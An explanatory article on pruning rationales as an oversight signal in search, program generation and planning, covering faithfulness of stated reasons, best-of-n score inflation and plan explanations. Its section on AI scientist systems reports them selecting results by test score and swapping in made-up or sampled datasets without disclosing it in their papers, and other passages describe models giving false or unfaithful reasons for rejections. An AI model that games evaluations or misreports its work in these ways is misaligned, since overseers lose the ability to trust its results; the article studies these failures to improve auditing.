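# Pruning Rationales as an Oversight Signal in AI Search and Program Generation

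## What is a pruning rationale?

A pruning rationale is the reason an AI system records, or gives when someone asks, for discarding a possible answer during a search. Route planners, chess programs, theorem provers (programs that look for mathematical proofs) and coding agents all rely on search. They produce many possible answers, discard nearly all of them and return the rest. An overseer, meaning any person or program that has to decide whether to trust the result, usually sees only what the system returns, not the discarded answers that pruning rationales are about.

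### Candidates, trees and evaluators

A candidate is a possible plan, proof step, program or answer that a search considers. Most searches build new candidates from old ones. For example, a route planner adds a road to a partial route, and a coding agent edits a program it wrote earlier. The search tree records which candidate came from which, with the starting point at its root. The evaluator distinguishes good candidates from bad ones, and may be a test suite, a scoring function or a model that reads and rates candidates. Pruning means dropping a candidate and everything the search would have built from it.

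Any large search needs pruning. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion different ten-step plans. In *Incorporating domain knowledge into neural-guided search via in situ priors and constraints*, Petersen, Santiago and Landajuela (2021) quote Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook: a practical algorithm "must avoid exploring all but a tiny fraction of the state space".

Sometimes the limit comes from outside, as in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students that allows 50 submissions per problem. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a method in which a model writes up to 200 programs in a round, submits 10 of them to the contest's hidden tests, and does this five times. Up to 950 of the 1,000 programs therefore never run on those tests. The method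 discards invalid programs, groups the rest by similarity, and submits the program from each group with the highest score on a rough local measure. Most of the unsubmitted programs are dropped because they resemble one that scored a little higher, not because anyone found them wrong. Even so, a version that the team adapted for the 2026 contest scored 535.4 points out of 600, above the best human score of 498.27.

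### Exact and heuristic pruning

Exact pruning provably cannot discard a solution better than the one the search returns. For example, suppose a delivery planner wants the shortest tour of twenty towns and already has a complete tour of 100 km. It can safely drop a partial tour that has reached 104 km, because no road has negative length and so every way of finishing that tour is at least 104 km long.

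The general method is branch and bound, which Morrison (2014) sets out in *New Methods for Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*. The algorithm keeps the best solution found so far, x̂, and a cost function f that it tries to make small. It splits the space of solutions into smaller and smaller sets, and it drops a set S only on a proof that f(x) ≥ f(x̂) for every x in S. Once no unexplored set remains, x̂ must be optimal. (Some solvers also write out a certificate, a record that lets an independent program check that the search lost nothing.)

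Heuristic pruning relies on an estimate that may be wrong. In chess programming, forward pruning means discarding a move without searching it further because it seems unlikely to matter. Lim and Lee (2006) point out in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search* that every such technique carries some risk of error, which programmers accept in order to search deeper. In a game with b moves at every position, one wrong value at a randomly chosen position changes the value two levels further up with a probability of at most 1/b, so the search filters out most isolated mistakes. But the number of positions grows with depth faster than the filtering can compensate. If the error rate per position stays constant, a rule that is right about nearly every candidate can still make a large search unreliable.

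Lim and Lee also found that the effect of pruning depends on whose moves the program prunes. Wrongly pruning some of the player's own moves can hide the best move, but it cannot make the program rank a bad move above a good one it has evaluated correctly. Wrongly pruning the opponent's replies can, because the missing reply may be the one that refutes the bad move. Similarly, a system outside games that discards a good option probably ends up with a worse one, but if it discards a good objection, it may return something that doesn't work.

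A pruning rule can be strict without being exact. Petersen and colleagues studied a search for formulas that fit a set of data, and tested rules that forbid certain formulas outright. One rule fixes the order of the terms in a sum, so the search can generate x + y but never y + x. This rule is exact because it loses nothing. Another rule forbids putting one trigonometric function inside another. It is equally strict but heuristic, because if the true formula contains sin(cos x), the search can never find it. Over twelve benchmark problems, the search recovered the right formula in 57.5% of runs with no rules, 71.7% with the ordering rule and 83.3% with the trigonometric rule. The heuristic rule helped more, which partly explains why designers keep using such rules.

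### Four sorting programs

Suppose a coding system has to supply a program that sorts a list of whole numbers. It writes four candidates. A test suite runs each one on some short lists and then on a list of 100,000 numbers in random order, with a time limit of two seconds. If more than one program passes, a language model reads those that passed, comments on them and picks the one to keep.

| Program | How it sorts | What happens | What the log holds |
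|---|---|---|---|
| A | Puts the numbers in a set, then lists the set in order | Fails a test | Input 3, 1, 3; expected 1, 3, 3; got 1, 3 |
| B | Swaps neighbours until none is out of order | Exceeds the time limit | Still running at 2.0 seconds |
| C | Splits the list around its first number, then treats each part the same way | The model drops it | 0.3 seconds; all tests pass; "fragile" |
| D | Halves the list, sorts the halves, merges them | The system returns it | 0.4 seconds; all tests pass |

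The log holds a counterexample to A, in which one of the 3s disappears because a set keeps only one copy of each number. Anyone can check this without trusting the system by running A on three numbers. A proof or counterexample is the strongest kind of rationale, and this one proves that A is wrong. However, it is only a heuristic reason to reject the programs that would have grown out of A. One of these is a one-line repair that keeps the duplicates, and pruning A removes it too, even though it never failed a test. In branch and bound, the proof has to cover the whole set of candidates being pruned, so it justifies rejecting all of them.

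B's rationale is a score, in this case a running time over the two-second limit. An overseer can check it by running B again, though the result depends on the machine, and somebody chose the limit. Those caveats would matter a good deal for a program that took 2.1 seconds, but they don't matter much for B, which may need around five billion comparisons on a list of that length.

A repeatable score can also be misleading. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and rewrite programs that decide which parts of another model's stored context to delete. One rewrite lost the code that limited how much to keep, so the program kept everything and the evaluator gave it a falsely high score. Running the test again would have produced the same score. The researchers had to add a check on the program's output.

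For C, the log gives one word, "fragile." This is a decision-time reason, meaning that the model wrote it before or while rejecting the candidate. An overseer first has to work out what the word could mean, and here it fits a real fault. If C is given a list of 100,000 numbers that is already sorted, it splits off one number at a time, going 100,000 levels deep, which makes it crash in many programming languages. The test suite never triggers this fault because its long list is in random order, so an overseer who follows up on the word also finds a gap in the tests.

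Suppose a user asks the next day why the system did not choose C, and the model answers that C was slower than D. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning a reason that the same system, or another one, produces after the rejection. It would have seemed plausible without the log, but it is false, since the log shows that C took 0.3 seconds and D took 0.4.

### What decided, and what the words say

The selection rule is the computation that decides which candidates survive. For A and B, it is ordinary code that compares outputs and measures time, and an overseer can inspect it. For C, it is the language model's internal computation, and the word "fragile" is part of the model's output.

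Real coding agents differ a lot on this point. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 of them. Agentless generates about 20 to 40 patches (proposed changes to the code) independently and takes a majority vote, so the only reason for rejecting a patch is that it lost the vote. Moatless Tools assigns rewards between −100 and +100 to steps in a search tree and passes them back up the tree, so a late failure can count against the early steps that led to it. DARS-Agent shows the alternatives to a critic model, which names its choice without giving a numerical reward. An overseer with the records could recount the votes in Agentless or redo the arithmetic in Moatless Tools, but there is no calculation to redo for the critic's choice in DARS-Agent.

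When the selection rule is not visible, the value of the stated reason depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns against confusing faithfulness with being right about the task, because a sound argument for an answer may not be the one the model used.

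The rationale for rejecting C can be true without explaining the rejection. The model called C "fragile", and it is. But suppose the model tends to keep whichever program it reads last, and it read D last. If it saw the same two programs in the opposite order, it would keep C and find some fault with D. C's fragility would then have nothing to do with its rejection.

A reason can also be false of the candidate but faithful to the model's decision, as it would be if the model had misread C as a copy of B, dropped it because it seemed slow, and said so. This matters for interpreting the evidence because false reasons are common. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among candidates with short written profiles and to name what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints named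 something that the profile did contain. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that models choosing between equally qualified applicants sometimes justified their choice with "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. An overseer can easily catch such errors by comparing the reason with the candidate, but that does not reveal what decided the choice. The model may have misread the text or had some other reason.

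Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that nobody can directly observe the model's reasoning to compare it with the explanation, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. An overseer can still intervene, however. When a model rejects something for lacking a feature, Rastogi proposes adding the feature and seeing whether the choice changes. For C, that means rewriting the program so that ordered lists no longer break it, then asking the model again. If the model still rejects C but now cites its variable names, "fragile" probably had little effect on the first choice.

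*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates explanatory faithfulness (the reason reflects how the model decided) from causal faithfulness (the decision also depended on the reason as written). Only a reason that comes before the decision can be causally faithful. A post-hoc explanation can still be accurate, and experimenters can still test it, but it cannot have caused the decision. Sun notes that even step-by-step reasoning that precedes an answer may be a rationalisation of it. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, which fits a case where reading order was the main influence on a close decision and "fragile" settled it.

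An overseer deciding whether to look at rejections therefore faces two questions. The first is whether the rejections contain information that the overseer needs and the final answer lacks. In the sorting example they did, since nothing about D would have led anyone to ask what happens to C on an ordered list. The second is whether the overseer can trust the model's stated reasons to supply that information. Rejections can be informative even if the stated reasons are unreliable. The failed test against A, for example, would be useful even if nothing the model wrote about its choices reflected how it made them.

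## What can rejected candidates reveal that the final answer cannot?

Whether an overseer needs the rejected candidates depends on what someone claims about the answer. "This program passes the tests" means that at least one such program exists, which anyone can check by running it. "No shorter plan exists" is a claim about every candidate, including those the search rejected and those it never generated, so an overseer can't verify it from the plan alone.

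### Existence claims and universal claims

Suppose a delivery planner returns a 100 km tour of twenty towns. Adding up the road lengths confirms that a 100 km tour exists, but confirming that it is the shortest means ruling out about 6 × 10¹⁶ other tours. A heuristic search might look at a few million of them, so even a complete log of its rejections could not prove the claim. Branch and bound can prove it by showing that whole sets of tours contain nothing shorter, without building most of those tours. A single rejected tour of 97 km would be enough to refute the claim.

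"This was the best of our runs" is also a universal claim, but it covers only runs that happened, so a complete log is enough to check it. In the sorting example, suppose the developers advertised D as the fastest program that passed the tests. The log shows that C passed in 0.3 seconds and D in 0.4, so the claim is false. Nobody could have learned this from D alone. The log must be complete because a developer can make any run look like the best by leaving out better ones.

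Other claims depend on rejected candidates less obviously. "Our method beats the old one by three points" and "each result costs $200 of computing" both depend on how many attempts someone made and which ones they counted, though they sound like facts about the answer.

For existence claims, there is a good case for ignoring rejected candidates altogether. If a reliable check exists, the discarded candidates don't affect whether the answer passes. A correct proof, for example, is correct however many wrong ones came before it. Reading the rejected candidates takes time and money, and the model's reasons for rejecting them may be false or unfaithful, so an overseer who reads those reasons could end up worse informed. On this view, the money should go into better checks.

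The argument holds when the check covers everything the overseer cares about, but in the sorting example it didn't. Program C passed every test and could still crash on a list that was already in order, and the word "fragile" in the log was the only sign of a gap in the tests. Once somebody adds the missing test, the overseer no longer needs the log to find that fault, so some of the value of rejections is temporary because it comes from improving the check.

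### Grading steps or grading answers

Since at least 2022, researchers training models to do mathematics have compared two ways of checking a model's work. Outcome supervision rewards the model for reaching the right final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of its reasoning.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on the final answer alone, using school-level maths problems. Both led to about the same rate of wrong final answers, and outcome feedback needed less human labelling. But a model can reach the right answer through a wrong step, which feedback on the answer alone does not penalise. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on steps, or a learned model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with the right answer, the paper's best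 system cut the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the previous best.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared two scoring models on harder competition problems. One was trained on final answers and the other on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When each model chose the best of many solutions to the same problem, the step-trained model chose a correct one 78% of the time and the answer-trained model 72%. The two models had different training data, but feedback on steps also did better in a smaller controlled comparison.

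Work from 2025 is more favourable to outcome feedback. DeepSeek relied heavily on checking final answers and running tests to train its R1 model, and reported that process supervision did not work well. The developers found it hard to define a step, judge whether it was right, and stop the model from exploiting a learned judge. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that if the training data cover enough of the possible behaviour, learning from outcomes instead of process feedback increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

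This debate is about the steps that lead to a solution. An overseer could check every step of the returned solution, find them all sound, and still not know that the system had picked it from a hundred candidates because it scored well by chance.

### How choosing the best inflates a score

Suppose someone writes 100 programs that answer yes-or-no questions by guessing, and gives each program the same 100 questions. On average a program gets 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5, and the best one will probably get about 62 or 63. If they publish only that program and its score, the program will seem to have learned something, because a single guessing program has less than a 1% chance of scoring 63 or higher.

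More generally, suppose n equally worthless candidates receive scores that are pure noise, independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the highest score to be z, one candidate has to score z and the other n − 1 have to score less. The expected highest score is therefore

E[max] = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

where φ(z) is the normal density at z and Φ(z) is the probability that a single score falls below z. For n = 100 this comes to about 2.5.

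| Number of candidates | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The number rises quickly at first, then slowly, so knowing whether a developer made one attempt or a hundred matters more than knowing whether it made a hundred or a thousand. Choosing among very few candidates does less harm. For example, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on ten research-level mathematics problems and, for some of them, having people pick the best of a few attempts.

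In practice, candidates usually differ in real quality as well as in luck. If both are normally distributed, the expected share of the winner's lead that is real is τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of real quality and σ is that of the noise. The rejected candidates' scores help to estimate this share. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the hundred scores also have a standard deviation of about 5, noise explains all the variation and the winner's lead is due to luck. If they have a standard deviation of 10, their variance is 100 and noise accounts for 25 of it, so about three-quarters of the lead is real. The winner's score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. The calculation uses only the candidates' scores, so it does not require written reasons.

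An overseer can also avoid the problem without the rejected candidates, by testing the winner on 100 new questions. A guessing program's expected score on these is 50, however well it did before. Where such a test is easy to run, it is probably better than reading the log. But it works only if neither the developer nor the system has already used those questions to choose between candidates, and an overseer cannot tell that from the final answer alone.

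### Two AI scientists and an invented task

AI scientist systems use language models to plan experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper about the results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning to ensure that the data was not in either system's training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule labels "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from examples.

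Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit models on the training set, use the validation set to choose between them, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new data. If they choose by test score instead, the test set no longer provides an independent check, and the chosen model's score is inflated in the way described above.

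To check whether the systems did this, the team took five candidates from the logs of each of 20 projects. Each candidate was a complete experiment, with its plan, code and results, and the five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The team made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They ran the system's own selection mechanism ten times on each version of each set, for a total of 200 choices per version. A mechanism that ignored test scores would have made about the same choices on both versions.

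| System | Candidate's rank on training and validation | Chosen with original scores | Chosen with test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems favoured candidates with good test scores, which they should never have used for selection. The effect was much larger in The AI Scientist v2, which chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. The experiment does not show how inflated the systems' ordinary results are, because real candidates rarely have exactly opposite rankings on validation and test data. A reader of the finished paper would see only one test score, but someone with the log could see that the system had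 passed over a candidate with better validation results.

The systems also chose their datasets badly. The researchers offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked for four. In 945 runs where Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82.4% of the time, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 favored easy datasets when the prompt included the best previous score on each one. The easiest group then made up 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Nobody could detect either bias from a single paper, and a single log would not have helped much more. The researchers found both by comparing hundreds of runs.

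An experiment meant to catch systems peeking at the test data revealed another failure by accident. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. It had used a sample of the data or made up a new dataset rather than peeking, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. In one of them, the log included a reason for creating new data, to make training or prototyping faster, but the paper disclosed neither the reason nor the switch. This written reason for setting the original data aside was useful to an overseer whether or not it was faithful, because it drew attention to a substitution that nobody had authorised.

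The study found no case of either system training on the test data or deliberately misusing metrics, such as by reporting whichever measure of accuracy looked better. The team gave the systems two equally valid measures and added noise that lowered one of them. When the prompt listed the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, even in the ten where the noise had made it the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both measures with others. These choices were arbitrary, but they did not consistently favour good results.

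### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then asked how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the paper. For each of the four failures (poor choice of datasets, leakage of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and selection by test score), they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the failure, so guessing would be right half the time. The auditor, a language model (a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash), judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

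| Failure | Accuracy from paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. Adding the logs and code improved its results a lot, but only part of that improvement concerns rejected candidates. The biggest gain was in detecting leaked test data, and the evidence for that is in the code of the experiment the system kept. The systems had not produced this failure themselves, so the researchers planted it by hand, editing the code and logs to match, and planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Selection by test score is the most relevant failure, since detecting it means comparing the reported result with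 the ones the system dropped. The auditor caught 32% of the real cases from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code, while its false alarm rate hardly changed (25% and 27%).

False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the experiment, where probably fewer than half of all projects have a given failure. With logs and code, the auditor flagged 78.3% of the flawed projects and 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would correctly flag about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the others, so only about 22% of its warnings would be right. Those warnings would still help an overseer decide which projects to look at first, and newer models may well do better, but the overseer would need to look more closely before rejecting a paper. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

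### How many problems did the model try?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI was therefore selecting mostly between problems rather than between many proofs of the same problem, and it published nothing on about 3,600 of the problems.

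For many of the theorems, it doesn't matter how many other problems the model failed to solve. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One of these shows that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The claim covers infinitely many numbers, but its proof is finite and can be checked. The formal statement of the theorem is nine lines long, so a mathematician can confirm that it is the right one, and the computer checks the proof.

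The number of attempts does matter if the check can make mistakes. Suppose two laboratories each find 350 correct proofs, and their reviewers wrongly approve 1% of incorrect ones. The first laboratory tried 400 problems, so it has 50 incorrect proofs and about a 40% chance of publishing at least one of them. The second tried 4,000, has 3,650 incorrect proofs, and will publish about 36 of them, which is 9% of its total output. The reviewers are equally careful in both places, but a reader has much more reason to doubt a proof from the second. (The calculation assumes that the model always submits a proof. A model that admits failure would give the reviewers fewer chances to go wrong.)

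The actual release contained errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Claims about the model's ability depend even more directly on the count. Results on 372 of 4,000 problems give a success rate of 9.3%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate of full solutions is about 6%. According to Leech and colleagues, the company had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Success rates also depend on how hard the problems are, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model got worse.

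The same is true of cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took computing power equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, the company used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each problem on which it had something to publish. Its previous release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, put the cost of finding ten solutions at about $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) observed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution, and an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* made the same complaint. The omission doesn't make the ten proofs less correct, but it meant that nobody outside the company could work out what a solution really cost.

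Mathematicians have since asked for this information. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), recommendations from an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, draws on more than 600 survey replies. The group asks any laboratory that releases many results at once to state how many problems of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve, and how it chose the problems. It also asks for the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result. OpenAI published the number of attempts a week later, but gave prompts and summaries for only ten results.

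The number of failed attempts is enough to correct a success rate or a cost, but the attempts themselves could also help find errors in the results that have no Lean proof. If the model's wrong proofs tend to fail in the same few ways, referees would know where to look first. Reading all the failures would take a huge amount of work. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens (word fragments), so 3,600 failures of similar length would total roughly 4 to 70 billion. Reading a random sample of a hundred would take less than 3% as much work and would probably show the most common mistakes.

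## How do planners explain the options they did not take?

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It uses a model that lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. Because the model is explicit, a planner can sometimes identify why part of its search failed, so nobody has to read through the failures one at a time.

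### Learning from dead ends

In explanation-based learning, which dates from the 1980s, a planner finds the reason for a failure and turns it into a rule for pruning later searches. Suppose a workshop has to make a metal blank both cylindrical and polished. The blank starts out cool, but neither cylindrical nor polished. The model contains three actions:

| Action | Requires | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
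| Roll | Nothing | Cylindrical shape | Polish, coolness |
| Lathe | Nothing | Cylindrical shape | Polish |
| Polish | A cool blank | Polish | Nothing |

The solution is to use the lathe and then polish, but suppose the planner first tries Roll for the shape and Polish for the finish. Rolling removes polish, so Roll has to come before Polish. Rolling also heats the blank, and polishing requires a cool one, so Roll can't fall between the start and Polish. Both remaining branches fail, because Roll can't come before the start, and putting it after Polish contradicts the order already chosen.

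In each branch, the planner now looks for the smallest set of constraints that contradict each other. In one branch, these are "Roll comes before the start" and "the start comes before Roll". In the other, they are "Roll comes after Polish" and "Roll comes before Polish". The planner then carries each contradiction back up the search tree and, at every decision, keeps only the constraints that were there before it. The decision to put Roll after Polish added half of the second contradiction, so only "Roll comes before Polish" remains. Similarly, only "the start comes before Roll" remains of the first. The two branches cover every way of keeping the blank cool, so any plan that has both remaining constraints and relies on the blank's initial coolness must fail.

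The planner continues upwards through the decisions to add Polish and Roll. At the top, only two conditions are left: the goal requires a polished blank, and the blank is not polished at the start. Whenever both hold, using Roll to shape the blank will fail. The planner replaces this blank with a variable so that the rule covers any object, then stores the rule. The next time it has to make something cylindrical and polished, it rejects Roll immediately.

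This pruning rationale is a proof, and the planner prunes with the stored rule itself, so the reason is faithful by construction. However, the proof depends on the model being accurate. If the workshop buys a cooling fan, it can roll a blank, cool it and polish it, but the old rule will still reject that plan.

A planner can abandon a branch without proving that it fails. Planners often limit the length of a plan because some branches would otherwise go on forever. For example, a block-stacking plan might require block A to stay on top of block B throughout, and also require B to be moved, which is possible only if B is clear, meaning nothing is on it. The planner can keep adding steps without detecting the conflict until it reaches the limit. A learning planner can then apply a stricter check, such as the physical law that a block with something on top is not clear, and may find a real contradiction.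 If it finds none, the only reason it can give for stopping is that the plan got too long. It then can't prove that branches further up the tree fail either, because that requires proving that every way of continuing them fails.

Proved pruning rules differ in what they guarantee. The strictest kind guarantees that the pruned branch contains no solution. A weaker kind guarantees only that some solution remains elsewhere, so the planner can still solve the problem but may discard a plan the user would have preferred.

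### Asking for a different plan

These rules help the planner, but people reading a finished plan usually want to know why it differs from what they expected. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of the 168 asked for a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?" The most common question was why the plan contained a certain action (75), followed by why it used one action and not another (35).

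Their method answers such a question by making a new plan. If Π is the original planning problem and φ is the user's condition, the planner solves a restricted problem, Π × φ, whose solutions must solve Π and satisfy φ. The user then sees the two plans side by side, with the differences highlighted, and can add further conditions.

In the paper's running example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. Jerry carries a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 by way of shelves 4 and 5. A user who questions this route can forbid the trip from 4 to 5. Jerry's only other route goes the opposite way round the ring and takes 16 units of time instead of 9, which shows the user how much time the original choice saved.

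To find out whether planners can respond quickly enough, the researchers generated 840 restricted problems from twelve benchmark problems. The planner failed to solve 86 of them within its time limit, which was usually three minutes. It had not proved any of these impossible, so the accurate explanation would be that it ran out of time. A user could easily take "no plan found" to mean that the alternative cannot work.

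Some of the restrictions led to better plans than the original. The largest improvement came on a problem about moving and stacking crates, where replacing one action shortened the plan from about 256 units of time to 171. Adding a restriction can never improve on the best possible plan, so in these cases the answer to "why not do it this way?" is that this way is better and the planner missed it. The restrictions were random, so a person who knows the job well might find such improvements more often.

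When the alternative is worse, the user may want to know why. In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) look for the cause by removing details from the model until the two plans cost the same. Suppose a plan using truck 1 costs 10, and a plan using truck 2 costs 14 because truck 2 is too heavy for a bridge and has to take a longer route. Without the weight limit, both plans cost 10, so the weight limit explains the difference.

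Removing the need to drive would also make the costs equal, perhaps at 2 each for loading and unloading, but it would be a much worse explanation. The method separates the two cases with these measures:

convergence = 1 − (cost difference after the change) / (cost difference before it)

perturbation = (change in the original plan's cost) / (original plan's cost)

Both changes have a convergence of 1, meaning that each accounts for the whole difference. Removing the weight limit has a perturbation of 0, while removing the driving has a perturbation of 0.8. The preference for low perturbation comes from a separate study, in which people explaining cost differences tended to choose a few details that accounted for the whole difference and left the original plan unchanged.

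This kind of answer takes time because the planner has to solve the problem again for each change it considers. On benchmark problems, the fastest version took an average of 218 seconds to find the first change that explained the whole difference, compared with 323 seconds for an unguided search.

### Which goals conflict?

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) point out in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* another weakness of comparing two plans, which is that the plans may differ in ways unrelated to the question. Suppose a user asks why the plan leaves out a certain parcel, and the new plan delivers that parcel but leaves out two others. The user can't tell whether both had to be left out or whether the planner found a poor alternative.

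Eifler and colleagues therefore look for answers that hold for every possible plan. They study problems with more goals than any plan can achieve, usually because fuel, time or money is limited. A set of goals is a minimal unsolvable set if no plan achieves all of them, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. In their example, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three, so the three deliveries form a minimal unsolvable set. If a user asks why the plan leaves out one package, the answer is that delivering it would mean giving up one of the other two. With 16 units of fuel, the truck can deliver all three.

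One way to find these sets is to start with all the goals and use a planner to check whether any plan achieves them. If none does, the algorithm removes one goal in every possible way and tests each smaller set. It stops removing goals from a set once that set is solvable. An unsolvable set is minimal if removing any one goal makes it solvable. The planner can reuse much of its information about dead ends from one test to the next, but n goals have 2ⁿ subsets, so ten goals could require up to 1,024 tests and twenty over a million. Answering a question about a single goal takes less computation because the algorithm can treat that goal as compulsory and vary only the others.

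The method can also reveal that a plan left something out for no good reason. Suppose the goal Q does not belong to any minimal unsolvable set. Then adding Q to a set of achievable goals can never make that set unachievable, so some plan achieves Q along with everything that the current plan achieves. The planner just missed it. (All of this depends on real proofs that the unsolvable sets have no plan, which some planners can write out as certificates. A timeout is not enough.)

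Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, extends the idea to the follow-up question of why two goals conflict, and answers it with the smallest change in the limits that would remove the conflict. In one example, a Mars rover with 8 units of energy cannot send back both soil sample data from a rock and a photograph of an icy area. With 9 units it can, if the scientists give up its X-ray images, another photograph and a soil sample from the ice. They can then decide whether charging the battery for longer is worthwhile.

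### When no plan exists

Sometimes the user's alternative is impossible. One failed attempt does not prove this, because another might succeed, and a full proof may be far too long to read. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) explains impossibility by simplifying the planning model and finding a necessary step that no plan can reach.

Their algorithm makes simpler models by leaving out facts, such as the positions of rocks that block a rover's path. Leaving out a fact can only remove restrictions, so every plan that works in the full model also works in the simpler one. Therefore, if no plan works in the simpler model, none works in the full model. The algorithm looks for the simplest model in which the problem is still impossible, since that is the easiest for a person to understand.

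The algorithm then looks for a specific subgoal that cannot be reached. It can't derive subgoals from the impossible problem itself, because that problem has no plans and therefore no steps that all its plans share. Instead, it uses an even simpler model in which the problem is solvable and lists the subgoals that every plan there must achieve. Finally, it tests these subgoals in order in the impossible model and reports the first one that no plan can reach.

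For example, a woman asks a taxi service for one taxi for herself and three friends, and the service offers two. Any plan with a single taxi must at some point put three passengers in it, but a new city regulation allows only two. The explanation consists of the regulation and the subgoal it rules out. She can check whether the regulation exists without reading anything about the search.

### Explaining the problem or explaining the search

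Explanations based on re-planning, goal conflicts and unreachable subgoals describe which plans the model allows and the costs of those plans. These facts about the planning problem may have little to do with why the search dropped a particular branch. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process.

Suppose a delivery planner has a faulty formula that makes every route over a mountain pass look ten times longer than it is, so the search drops those routes early. A customer asks why the plan avoids the pass. The system makes a new plan that must use the pass, finds that it is 4 km longer than the original, and gives that as the answer. The answer is true, and it is a good reason to keep the original plan. But the search dropped the pass because of the faulty formula, and it will do so again even when the pass is shorter.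 This resembles the sorting example, where program C was fragile but the model might have rejected it for another reason.

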